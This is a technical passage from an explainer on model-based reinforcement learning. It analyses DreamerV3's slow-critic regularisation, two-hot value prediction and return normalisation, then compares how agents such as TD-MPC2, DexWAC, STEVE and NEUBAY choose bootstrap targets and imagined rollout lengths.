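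This lag is short for the agent. On Atari, DreamerV3 makes one update for every 128 frames, so 49 updates cover about 6,300 frames, or less than two minutes of play. On the robot control tasks, it makes one update for every four environment steps, so the lag is about a fifth of an episode.

### The pull with a fixed target

To see what the pull does on its own, take a single state whose target y never changes, and use a squared error instead of DreamerV3's loss. Each update changes the critic's value V and the slow value θ as follows:

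V ← V + α[(y − V) − κ(V − θ)]
θ ← θ + 0.02(V − θ)

θ stops changing only when it equals V. The pull is then zero, so V stops changing only when it equals y. The pull therefore doesn't bias the result, unlike the ridge term in the two-state example, which keeps pulling towards zero.

The pull towards θ slows learning. Suppose that V and θ start at 0, y is 1 and α is 0.1. Without the pull, V gets halfway to y in 7 updates and 90 per cent of the way in 22. With κ = 1, this takes 14 and 176 updates, because V soon reaches a point about halfway between θ and y, and its progress then depends on how fast θ rises.

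The delay can be measured as the sum, over all updates, of the fraction of the original gap between V and y that remains. Without the pull, this sum is 1/α, or 10 updates in this example. The pull adds exactly 49κ, whatever the step size, bringing the total here to 59. The extra delay matters little if the critic already learns slowly. With α = 0.001, for example, the sum rises only from 1,000 to 1,049.

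### How quickly a new reward spreads

A target network would not slow learning in this example, because it only supplies bootstrap values and the fixed target here contains none. A target network does slow learning when value has to pass from one state to another.

Suppose the corridor robot has never received a reward, and the world model then learns that a step from square 1 reaches the charger. The table shows each square's estimated value as a percentage of its correct value, assuming one-step targets, an exact fit at every update, and the same EMA copy for both methods.

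| Updates | Square 1, target network | Square 1, pull | Square 2, target network | Square 2, pull | Square 3, target network | Square 3, pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 54 | 17 | 29 | 1 | 15 |
| 50 | 100 | 69 | 63 | 46 | 26 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 82 | 86 | 63 | 59 | 46 |
| 200 | 100 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 91 | 71 |

The target network adds an average delay of 49 updates each time value passes from one square to the next. The pull adds the same delay at every square, including the first, but it lets part of the new value through at once because the targets use the current critic. After 10 updates, square 3 has 15 per cent of its correct value with the pull and 1 per cent with the target network. After 100 updates, every square has more of its correct value with the target network.

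DreamerV3's longer targets increase the target network's advantage. When the reward comes on the fifth imagined step, the lambda-return includes most of it directly. A critic with a target network could then learn 81 per cent of the starting state's correct value in the first update, compared with 41 per cent for a critic regularised towards the slow critic.

So DreamerV3's method doesn't generally spread rewards faster, but it has the advantage of smoothing out noise. Suppose a state's imagined returns vary from update to update with a standard deviation of 1. A critic that fits each new return exactly would vary just as much, and a target network wouldn't reduce the part that comes from the predicted rewards. When the critic is also pulled toward the slow critic's predictions, its value varies by about half as much.

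### Predicting values by classification

The slow critic limits how fast values change, but the size of each update also depends on the loss. With a squared error, the gradient is proportional to the gap between the predicted value and the target. If the critic predicts 0 and the target is 10,000, the update is 10,000 times as large as for a target of 1. Hafner and colleagues warn that such large updates can make learning diverge.

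DreamerV3 treats the prediction as a classification problem instead, with each possible return as a class, or bin. Hafner and colleagues specify 255 bins in the first version of the DreamerV3 paper, from January 2023. They are evenly spaced on the scale

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which is close to x for small numbers and logarithmic for large ones. Far from zero, each bin is about 17 per cent larger than the one before.

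Most returns fall between two bins, so the target divides its probability between them, which is called two-hot encoding. A return of 100 lies between the bins at 95.2 and 111.7. The target gives these bins probabilities of 71 and 29 per cent, so that their weighted average is 100. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities and the critic's. For each bin, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw output is the critic's probability minus the target's, so it always lies between -1 and 1, however large the return.

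The 2023 version calculates V by averaging the bins on the symlog scale and converting the average back to an ordinary number. Later versions convert each bin first and then average. If a state leads to a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, the 2023 method gives a value of about 31, while the later method gives the correct 500. The 2023 method therefore undervalues states with positive but uncertain returns, even when the critic's probabilities are exactly right.

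The second method removes this bias but makes V very sensitive to small probabilities on extreme bins. The top bin is at about 485 million, so giving it a probability of one in a million adds about 485 to V. The bounded gradient limits how far one update can change the network's outputs, but a small change in those outputs can still change V a lot.

### Why the output weights start at zero

The same sensitivity helps explain why DreamerV3 initialises the output weights of the critic and the reward predictor to zero. All bins then start with the same probability, and because their values are symmetric around zero, V is 0 in every state. With random weights, the bins would not cancel. If the top bin's probability were 1 per cent higher than the bottom bin's (0.396 per cent instead of 0.392), that difference alone would make V about 19,000.

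Rounding errors can have a similar effect. In the journal version, Hafner and colleagues advise summing the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, before combining them.

Zero initialisation only affects the start of training. It prevents the critic from learning from its own arbitrary initial predictions, but the critic may still later assign high values to states it has not trained on.

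### Return normalisation

Dividing the advantages by the percentile range S stabilises the actor's training but does not change the critic's targets. If all returns became ten times as large, S would eventually grow tenfold and the actor's updates would go back to their former size. Until then, the advantages would be too large, because S is a moving average with a decay of 0.99 and takes 69 updates to close half the gap.

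S excludes the top and bottom 5 per cent of returns, so a few extremely inflated values don't affect it. The actor keeps learning at a normal rate from the other states, but the inflated states get very large advantages. Suppose S is 10 and the critic overvalues the last state of one rollout by 10,000. The return at the start of that rollout rises by about 4,700 and its normalised advantage by 470, while ordinary advantages are around 1 or less.

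DreamerV3 also clips gradients. If the gradient for a weight matrix exceeds 30 per cent of the matrix's size, the optimiser scales the gradient down to that limit. This makes the update smaller, but the inflated state still largely determines its direction.

### What the ablations tested

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. The January 2023 version compares several alternatives for the critic and the actor:

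| DreamerV3's technique | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hot classification | Squared error on the symlog scale | Clearly worse |
| Symlog scale for rewards and values | Rewards divided by their running standard deviation | Worse |
| Symlog scale | Square-root scale from the agent R2D2 | Slightly worse |
| Pull towards the slow critic | Bootstrapping from the slow critic | About the same |
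| Dividing returns by S only when S is above 1 | Dividing by S however small it is | Much worse |
| Percentile range | Standard deviation of the returns or advantages | Worse when rewards are sparse |

The pull and the target network have similar average delays, so their similar results are plausible. But this experiment compares two ways of using a slow critic, so it doesn't show what happens without one.

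The journal version doesn't fill this gap. Its ablation discussion ranks two-hot prediction just after return normalisation, but doesn't mention removing the slow critic or the zero initialisation. It also omits the slow critic's new role from its list of the main changes from DreamerV2, which the first version had included.

The DreamerV3 papers therefore give good evidence for two-hot prediction and return normalisation, but not for the claim that the slow critic stabilises learning. That claim is reasonable, since the critic learns from its own predictions, but a direct test would set κ to 0 and leave everything else unchanged.

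### The same choice in newer agents

Newer agents don't agree on where the bootstrap values should come from.

| Agent | Source of the bootstrap values | Loss for the values |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | Copy replaced every 100 updates | Squared error |
| DreamerV3 | Current critic | Two-hot classification |
| DreamerV4 | Current critic | Two-hot classification |
| TD-MPC2 | EMA copies | Two-hot classification |
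| DexWAC, pretraining | Current critic | Huber loss |
| DexWAC, choosing among candidate actions | Current critic for Q, EMA copy at the end of the return for V | Squared error |

PyTorch's implementation follows DreamerV3. It gives the regulariser the same weight of 1 and moves the slow critic 2 per cent of the way towards the main critic at each update. Its loss function doesn't update the slow critic, so the user has to call a separate function after each training step or use a ready-made training routine that does so.

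Forgetting this call would do more than remove a safeguard. The slow critic would keep its initial value of 0 for ever, so the pull would no longer fade. In a task with a reward of 1 at every step, a critic with one-step targets would settle where

V = ½(1 + 0.997V)

which gives a value of about 1 instead of 333. The pull leaves the end point unchanged only because the slow critic keeps following the current one.

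DreamerV4 computes its lambda-returns with the current critic's values, as *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes. It also keeps a frozen copy of the actor as a "behavioral prior". Because this copy stays fixed, pulling the actor towards it changes the final policy. This suits an agent that trains on fixed recordings and can't collect new data to correct its mistakes.

### TD-MPC2: the lower of two lagged estimates

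TD-MPC2 uses target networks in the original sense. According to *TD-MPC2* (2023), it trains five critics and randomly disables 1 per cent of the units in one layer of each during training. The target uses two of them, chosen at random, and takes the lower estimate. Pseudocode in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for comparing world models, shows that both estimates come from EMA copies:

y = r + γ · min(Q̄ᵢ(z′, a′), Q̄ⱼ(z′, a′))

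The lag slows the feedback between the critics and their targets, while the minimum counteracts overestimation. DreamerV3 has no such correction for overestimation. Its slow critic restrains a falling value as much as a rising one, so it doesn't bias the estimates downward.

TD-MPC2 also bootstraps from safer states. The reward r comes from the replay buffer, and z′ encodes the recorded next observation, so the target doesn't depend on an imagined state. In BorderWorld, this would keep the values of impossible squares out of the targets. But the current policy chooses a′, so the critics may still have to estimate the value of an action that the agent has never tried in that state.

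TD-MPC2's predecessor, TD-MPC, learned to predict values and rewards with an ordinary regression loss. *TD-MPC2* reports that this made training unstable when rewards were large, which adds to the evidence for two-hot prediction.

### DexWAC: an EMA copy only where the return ends

*DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot agent that combines an actor, a world model and a critic in one large network. The actor outputs 16 actions at a time, and the world model predicts only the situation after the last of them. The network starts from an image-editing model with about four billion parameters, so a second copy would take a lot of memory.

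In pretraining, DexWAC has no target network and no slow critic. It processes the situations before and after each group of actions in a single pass, and uses the current critic's value for the later one in the target for the earlier one. Two features of the design make this less risky than it would be for DreamerV3:

- **A shorter outlook.** The discount factor is 0.99 per action, or 0.85 for each group of 16. A uniform error in the critic therefore halves in between four and five refits, compared with 22 for DreamerV3.
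- **Matching data.** The critic estimates the value of the behaviour in the recordings, and trains on states that this behaviour visited. For linear critics, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that learning converges when the training data match the policy in this way.

Cutting off the recording of a failed attempt is riskier, because its last state can supply a bootstrap value for earlier states but gets no target of its own. Edge-of-reach states caused trouble in offline learning in the same way. Here the states are real, and the critic may generalise well enough from similar ones, but Liu and colleagues don't report a test of this.

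After pretraining, they use two methods to improve the robot's behaviour in imagination. One trains the actor with PPO, again without an EMA copy. PPO restrains learning in other ways, by clipping changes in the critic's values and making at most four updates on each set of imagined rollouts.

The other method leaves the actor unchanged. The actor proposes several groups of actions, and the robot carries out the one with the highest Q. The critic for this method learns both V and Q from imagined rollouts, and here Liu and colleagues do use an EMA copy, which moves 2 per cent of the way per update, as in DreamerV3. It supplies only the value at the end of the rollout, in the target for V:

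target for V = R₁ + b₁R₂ + b₁b₂V_EMA(end)

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards for two groups of actions, and each b is 0.85, or 0 if the episode has ended, so the copy's value has a weight of up to 0.73. (The appendix's text describes rollouts of two groups, but its table of settings lists one.) The target for Q bootstraps from the current critic's V after one group, so Q responds to the latest V before the copy catches up. Q is still somewhat delayed, because V learns from the copy.

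The lag is also a larger fraction of training. The reported critic trained for only 500 updates, so an average lag of 49 updates is about a tenth of the run. The same lag is negligible over DreamerV3's 1.5 million updates on Atari.

The average success rate on eight simulated manipulation tasks was 65.5 per cent for the pretrained actor, 67.8 per cent with PPO, and 66.6 per cent with choosing among proposals. PPO improved the average in all three evaluation runs, but the gain from choosing among proposals is small compared with the variation between runs. The two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the EMA copy helped.

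Liu and colleagues saw signs of model exploitation when they trained for longer, especially with the second method. They explain that taking the best of several proposals amplifies the critic's ranking errors. An EMA copy can't correct these errors, because if the critic consistently overestimates an action's value, the copy's estimate will soon be just as high.

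## How far to roll out before trusting the critic: NEUBAY and density-guided boundaries

An EMA copy slows the growth of the critic's errors but doesn't remove them from the training targets. A longer rollout can reduce their share, but it adds more compounding error. Two results from 2026 seem to conflict on how long the rollout should be. The offline agent NEUBAY works best with rollouts of up to several hundred steps, while a modified DreamerV3 learned better when its returns ended after about six steps.

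### When one more step helps

Suppose the agent has imagined n steps in a deterministic environment and could end the target with V(sₙ). If it imagines one more step, it replaces V(sₙ) with rₙ + γV(sₙ₊₁). Let eₙ be the largest possible error in the predicted reward rₙ. Let εₙ be the largest possible error in V(sₙ), compared with the true value of the state that the real environment would have reached. The extra step lowers the worst-case error if

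eₙ + γεₙ₊₁ < εₙ

When the critic is equally wrong everywhere, by ε, this becomes

eₙ < (1 − γ)ε

With γ = 0.99 and a critic that is off by 10, another rollout step helps as long as the error in the next predicted reward is below 0.1. With γ = 0.997, the limit is 0.03. If the critic is nearly right, hardly any learned model is accurate enough for another step to help.

The balance differs between rollouts, and the agent can't observe either error directly. The methods below differ mainly in what they measure instead.

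### STEVE: weighting each length by its uncertainty

Model-based value expansion (MVE), introduced in early 2018, adds a fixed number of imagined steps to each target. This number had to be tuned for each task, with 10 steps used for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but only 3 for the two-legged Walker2d. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018) proposed mixing several rollout lengths and choosing the mixture separately for every target.

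STEVE trains four transition models, four reward predictors and four critics, whose combinations give 64 estimates of the target for every rollout length. It averages the estimates at each length, then combines these averages, weighting each by the inverse of the variance of its estimates. If the variance is 4 for the target with no imagined steps and 1 for the target with three, the second gets four times the weight of the first. A lambda-return also mixes lengths, but it uses the same weights for every state.

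The first test was a chain of 101 states with a single action, and the learned values were stored in a table. With a perfect model, MVE and STEVE needed a fifth as many samples as one-step bootstrapping. Buckman and colleagues then made the model jump to a random state 10 per cent of the time. MVE diverged, while STEVE still learned twice as fast as one-step bootstrapping.

On a simulated humanoid, variants of STEVE with equal weights or fixed lambda weights learned quickly at first, then fell behind DDPG, the model-free agent on which STEVE builds. Only STEVE's own weights kept it ahead of DDPG. This is good evidence for adapting the rollout length, although each variant had only two runs.

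On most tasks, STEVE gave about half of the weight to targets with at least one imagined step. That share fell almost immediately on the humanoid, the hardest task to model, and gradually on Swimmer, the simplest task, as the critics improved. So STEVE stopped using the model both when the model was poor and when the critics were good enough without it.

Variance is an imperfect substitute for error, however. Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate bias and left it out of the weights. If all the networks make the same mistake, as MBPO's probably did on the Control Suite, their estimates agree and STEVE weights them heavily.

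### A perfect model adds little to a good critic

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested how much value expansion methods could gain from better models. Their paper, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, extends the 2023 paper *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used the simulator as the model, which sets every eₙ to zero. If the critic were equally wrong everywhere, each extra rollout step should then help.

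They added between 0 and 30 imagined steps to the critic's targets in SAC, on five simulated control tasks with nine runs each. Performance peaked at five steps or fewer. Even then, a perfect model raised the final return by only about 20 per cent over plain SAC, and a learned model hardly raised it. On four simplified Atari games, extra steps didn't improve DQN even with a perfect model.

To find out why, they took the critic at 25 points in a SAC training run and compared its targets with the returns from 300-step rollouts in the simulator. The average target was almost the same at every rollout length. The critic was already about right on average, so replacing part of its estimate with true rewards changed little.

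The longer targets were much noisier because SAC's actor chooses actions partly at random, but this noise doesn't seem to explain the result. Averaging 30 rollouts for each target made no real difference, and neither did switching to DDPG, whose actor is deterministic. Palenicek and colleagues also varied the discount factor on an inverted pendulum, and the gains flattened out in the same way.

The averages being compared cover many states, so values that are too high in some states could cancel values that are too low in others. The tasks also favour learned models, because three of the five are versions of the Gym robots on which MBPO does well. The small gap between learned and perfect models may therefore not carry over to harder tasks.

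Retrace, which uses no model, did about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster. It extends the target with recorded rewards and gives less weight to sequences of actions that the current actor would be unlikely to take.

Palenicek and colleagues also used longer rollouts to train the actor by backpropagation, as the first Dreamer did, but long rollouts were often harmful. On HalfCheetah, the actor's gradients exploded at rollout lengths of 3 steps or more with the perfect model and 20 or more with the learned one, probably because the learned model smooths over the abrupt forces when a foot hits the ground. When an actor is trained this way, its gradients can limit the useful length of a rollout even if the model and the critic are both accurate.

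The study leaves out Dyna-style agents such as MBPO on the grounds that they obviously benefit from a perfect model, but this benefit isn't so obvious. MBPO often learned less efficiently than SAC even with a perfect model, and the offline agents of Sims and colleagues still failed with one.

### NEUBAY: long rollouts instead of a penalty

Most offline agents that use a world model combine short rollouts with a penalty for uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, by Ni, Derman and colleagues, introduces NEUBAY, an agent that uses neither. NEUBAY trains 100 models and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. It picks one model at the start of a rollout and keeps it to the end, whereas MBPO picks a network at random for every step. The actor and critic use the history of the episode so far, which lets the agent adapt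 as it observes how the real environment behaves.

A penalty for uncertainty can make an agent miss a better option. In a simple gambling game with two levers, the recordings cover only one, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty never tries the other lever. An agent trained in NEUBAY's way tries it briefly and then sticks to whichever pays more, so it loses a little if the new lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

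But without a penalty, nothing discourages the actor from heading for states at the edge of reach, whose values the critic has never learned. NEUBAY relies on long rollouts to reduce the influence of those values. Its critic still bootstraps after a single step, but every imagined state along the way gets its own target. If the critic fits all of these targets, the value of the first state consists of H predicted rewards plus γᴴ times the value of the last state.

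In the long corridor, three-step rollouts ended on square 7, and the critic's inflated value of 2 for that square made walking away from square 4 seem worth 1.46 instead of 0.73. With ten-step rollouts, the untrained square at the end would be square 14. If the critic also valued that square at 2, walking there from square 4 would seem worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.70, so the robot would turn back towards the charger.

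Real tasks need longer rollouts because their discount factors are higher. With γ = 0.99, the critic's value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64, and 0.006 after 512.

### Deciding where a rollout stops

NEUBAY measures ensemble disagreement, the standard deviation of the models' predictions, at each step of a rollout. Instead of using a fixed horizon, it ends the rollout when the disagreement passes a threshold. The critic then estimates the value of the last state.

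The threshold is based on how much the models disagree about the recorded data. When the setting ζ is 0.9, disagreement falls below the threshold for 90 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs, and when ζ is 1, the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the data. If the models disagreed about imagined states only as much as they do about recorded ones, rollouts would last about 10 steps on average at ζ = 0.9 and about 1,000 at ζ = 0.999.

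Layer normalisation stops the predictions from running away before the threshold can act. Each model predicts the next state as

ŝ′ = s + Wᵀ · ReLU(LN(ψ(s, a)))

where ψ(s, a) is a list of k numbers that the network computes from the state and action, and W holds the output weights. The normalisation, LN, rescales the list to a length of √k, however unusual the input. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can only shorten it. A single step therefore moves the prediction by at most √k‖W‖, where ‖W‖ measures how much the output weights can stretch a list, and H steps move it by at most H√k‖W‖.

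So the distance travelled can grow only in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. This keeps predictions from becoming absurd, but they can still be wrong, so NEUBAY also needs the threshold. On one set of HalfCheetah recordings, ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the model's accumulated error, which makes disagreement a useful signal of error there.

### What happened when the rollouts got shorter

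Ni and colleagues varied ζ on four groups of tasks. D4RL and NeoRL locomotion use simulated running and hopping robots, Adroit uses a robotic hand, and AntMaze uses a four-legged robot that must navigate a maze. The table gives average scores and leaves out the Adroit and AntMaze tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Tasks | ζ = 1 | ζ = 0.999 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
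| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

At ζ = 1, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 steps on nearly all the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, and at least 512 steps on some. The longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps.

Lowering the threshold reduced scores, and at ζ = 0.9 they fell to almost zero on 16 datasets. In these failures the critic's values were far above what the policy achieved. This points to the critic as the cause, because a lower threshold keeps rollouts in places where the models agree, which should make the predicted rewards more accurate. The size of the drop is less certain, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for ζ = 1 and did not retune them for shorter rollouts.

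Reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 20 lowered the average score on D4RL locomotion from 80.1 to 71.6, and reducing it to 5 lowered the score to 65.9. A smaller ensemble gives a cruder measure of disagreement and fewer possible versions of the environment to train on.

Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY was competitive but not the best. On D4RL locomotion it matched MOBILE, while the best method in the comparison scored 83.6. On NeoRL locomotion it scored 64.7, against 73.3 for the best method. It scored 21.1 on the full set of Adroit tasks and 28.8 on AntMaze, where the best model-based methods scored 28.1 and 64.9. It set the highest average so far on seven datasets, though only three of these gains were statistically significant.

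NEUBAY's performance depended on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour and on 5 of the 7 with better behaviour and fairly varied data, but on only 3 of the 15 that cover a narrow range of behaviour. On Hopper medium, one of these narrow datasets, it scored 54.2, and adding a penalty for uncertainty raised the score to 105.8. Long rollouts can therefore replace the penalty on many datasets, but not all.

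Like most work on these benchmarks, the paper chose settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which a truly offline agent could not do.

### Density-guided boundaries: shortening DreamerV3's returns

Gupta and Lee worked on an agent that keeps collecting data. Their version of DreamerV3 uses the usual γ and λ, imagines 14 steps, and decides for each rollout how many of those steps to trust.

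The decision depends on two extra networks trained on the world model's codes for recorded situations. One network predicts how the code changes after an action. The other learns to remove random noise from codes, and so learns the direction toward more typical codes. Together they assign an arrow to every point in the space of codes. At each imagined state, the program estimates whether the arrows around it spread apart or draw together. It keeps a running total that starts at 0 and falls wherever the arrows spread apart.

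A low total is meant to indicate that the rollout has entered unfamiliar territory, but Gupta and Lee caution that it is not a calibrated measure of model error. The total also can't show that a rollout began somewhere unfamiliar, because every rollout starts from 0.

A gate g between 0 and 1 turns the total into a decision. It enters the lambda-return as a multiplier on λ:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λgₜ₊₁)V(sₜ₊₁) + λgₜ₊₁Rₜ₊₁]

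This is the ordinary lambda-return when g = 1, but when g = 0 the target stops at the next state and uses the critic's value there.

A hard gate switches from 1 to 0 once the total falls below a threshold, and later states in that rollout drop out of the actor's and critic's training. A soft gate falls smoothly as the total approaches and passes the threshold. Each state's training weight is the product of all the gates up to that point, so five gates of 0.8 in a row reduce it to about a third. With either gate, the world model still generates all 14 steps, so the method saves no computation. Training took 2 to 7 per cent longer than with the original agent.

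### Results over ten runs

Gupta and Lee compared the gates with unmodified DreamerV3 on four Control Suite tasks and the Atari game Pong. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation over ten training runs, near the end of training.

| Task | DreamerV3 | Hard gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 946 ± 27 | 944 ± 28 | 951 ± 24 |
| Walker Run | 667 ± 46 | 744 ± 47 | 723 ± 30 |
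| Cheetah Run | 653 ± 57 | 790 ± 44 | 816 ± 30 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 823 ± 54 | 924 ± 94 | 825 ± 85 |
| Pong | 20.8 ± 0.2 | 20.5 ± 0.5 | 20.8 ± 0.2 |

The gains on Cheetah Run are large compared with the variation between runs. Pong and Walker Walk leave little room for improvement, since their maximum scores are 21 and 1,000. The hard gate still learned faster on Walker Walk, scoring 736 after 100,000 steps, compared with 544 for DreamerV3.

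On Cheetah Run, though, both gated agents were already ahead after 100,000 steps, with 433 against 382. In the runs for which Gupta and Lee plot the length of the returns, the gates came into use only after 200,000 steps. If the main runs had the same delay, the gates can't have caused the early lead.

### How much of the gain comes from the gates

In one of several control experiments that help separate the effect of the gates from the rest of the method, Gupta and Lee trained the extra networks but never used the gates. This agent also beat unmodified DreamerV3 on Cheetah Run. On Walker Run, its final return was similar to the hard-gate agent's, though the hard-gate agent had been ahead for much of training.

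Gupta and Lee also ran a control on Cheetah Run that left the noise-removing network out of the running total. The total never crossed the threshold, so the agent always used all 14 steps and was in effect another agent with the extra networks but no gates. It averaged 798 over the last fifth of training, compared with 832 for the full hard gate, which kept 6.35 steps on average.

Unmodified DreamerV3 finished at 653. By this rough comparison, about four-fifths of the improvement came without shortening the returns. It isn't clear why the extra networks help. Their losses don't change the world model's codes directly, but the networks share an optimiser and a limit on gradient size with the world model, which could alter its training.

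Cutting every rollout at the same point did not work as well as the hard gate. On Cheetah Run, Gupta and Lee used a fixed limit of six steps and kept the extra networks, so the comparison is fair. On Walker Run, they used five steps without the extra networks, so the effect of the fixed limit can't be separated from the effect of leaving out the networks. They tried only one fixed length per task, so a different length or a schedule might have done better.

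The most direct test of choosing a length for each rollout compared two versions that started from the same partly trained agent. One cut each rollout at its own chosen length, and the other shuffled those lengths among the rollouts in the batch, so both used the same set of lengths. The version with matched lengths finished higher, but the two curves crossed during training, and Gupta and Lee report no figures for the gap. The result weakly supports the idea that the running total is a good guide to which rollouts to shorten.

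The settings may also limit how much the total affects rollout length. In the threshold experiments, one step could change the total by at most 200, so a hard gate with a threshold of −900 has to keep at least five steps. If the same limit applied to the agent that kept 6.35 steps on average, many of its rollouts ended almost as early as they could, much like fixed-length rollouts.

Gupta and Lee also tested thresholds of −500 and −700, which cut rollouts earlier. For both kinds of gate, final returns on Cheetah Run were best at −900, which let rollouts run longest of the three, and worst at −500.

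A shorter return also reduces the total weight of the training losses, which might have acted like a smaller learning rate. When Gupta and Lee scaled the remaining weights back up, the average rose from 785 to 824, so the reduced weight did not cause the gain.

### Longer rollouts on a robot

Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that longer rollouts helped in a robot study from November 2026, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*. They start with a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and proposes 50 actions at a time. They leave this policy unchanged and train a small actor inside a latent world model to correct the proposals five actions at a time.

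On the longest tasks in LIBERO, success rose as imagined rollouts were lengthened from 10 to 25 to 50 robot steps. The world model predicts five robot steps at once, so even the longest rollout feeds predictions back into the model only nine times, fewer than a DreamerV3 rollout does.

Tang and colleagues also prepared the model for such rollouts by training it partly on its own predictions, as Talvitie had done, and scoring it at every step. On LIBERO's longest tasks, policies trained in this model succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 61.4 per cent for policies trained in a model that had learned only to predict one step from real inputs. The pretrained policy alone succeeded 52.0 per cent of the time.

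The end of a rollout matters even more for interpreting the result. The proposals run out after the fiftieth action, and the critic can't evaluate a correction without a proposal to correct. Tang and colleagues therefore count any reward after the rollout as zero. The only reward is 1 for completing the task, so a rollout that stops just before the robot succeeds gets the same return as a failure.

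This mistake is less frequent in longer rollouts. A rollout of 10 robot steps contains two predictions, so half of the critic's targets ignore the future. With 50 steps, only a tenth do. The same state can appear at the end of one rollout and in the middle of another, which lets value spread backwards, but the targets of zero still pull its value down. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about when to trust a critic, because the agent doesn't use one at the end of a rollout.

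Two other choices limited the harm from the model's errors. Early in training, most rollouts began close to the end of the task, where a few steps were enough to succeed. An additional training term kept the corrections small, so the actor couldn't stray far from the pretrained policy to exploit the model's errors.

### Why the best length differs

The agents' critics differed greatly in accuracy. In the tests by Palenicek and colleagues, the critic learned from fresh real data and was about right on average, so even perfect rewards could correct little. NEUBAY's critic has no fresh data, and its values rose far above the real returns when rollouts were short. Relying on hundreds of slightly wrong rewards was then better than relying on one badly wrong value. MBPO did best with rollouts of 1 to 25 steps, which makes sense for an agent that can check the values it overestimates.

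DreamerV3 loses little by stopping early because its discount factor, γ = 0.997, is so close to 1. If every value is 1 too high in a task that never ends, its 14-step lambda-return is 0.970 too high, and cutting the return to six steps raises this only to 0.984. The critic supplies almost the whole target either way, while the shorter return drops the eight least reliable reward predictions. However, the shorter return corrects errors more slowly, and a uniform error would take about 44 refits to halve instead of 23. To reduce the critic's share substantially, DreamerV3 would need rollouts as long as NEUBAY's. With the same discount factor, the last value still has a weight of 0.83 after 64 steps and 0.21 after 512.

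How the actor learns may also matter. On the Control Suite tasks, Gupta and Lee trained the actor by backpropagation through the rollout, the method that broke down on long rollouts in the tests by Palenicek and colleagues. Their gates may have helped partly by shortening the gradients' path. On Pong they used Reinforce, which doesn't send gradients through the model, and the gates didn't improve the final score. This is only weak evidence, though, because the Pong scores were so close to the maximum.

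Model quality limits how far an agent can usefully roll out. NEUBAY trains its models to convergence on a fixed dataset and ends a rollout when their predictions differ too much. DreamerV3's model keeps changing as new data arrive, and the original agent imagines the same number of steps however uncertain the model is. NEUBAY still did poorly on AntMaze, where the robot's legs constantly hit the ground and the data cover few routes. Ni and colleagues found this environment hard to model.

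No study has varied the critic, the discount factor, the actor's learning method and the model separately in one agent. For an agent with access to a simulator, a good first check, used by Palenicek and colleagues, is to run the current policy for a long time and compare the real returns with targets of different lengths, preferably state by state. An offline agent can't run its policy, so any check has to rely on indirect signs, such as values higher than the rewards in the data could produce. Ni and colleagues recommend watching for this overestimation and, if it appears, lowering the discount factor or slowing the memory network's learning.
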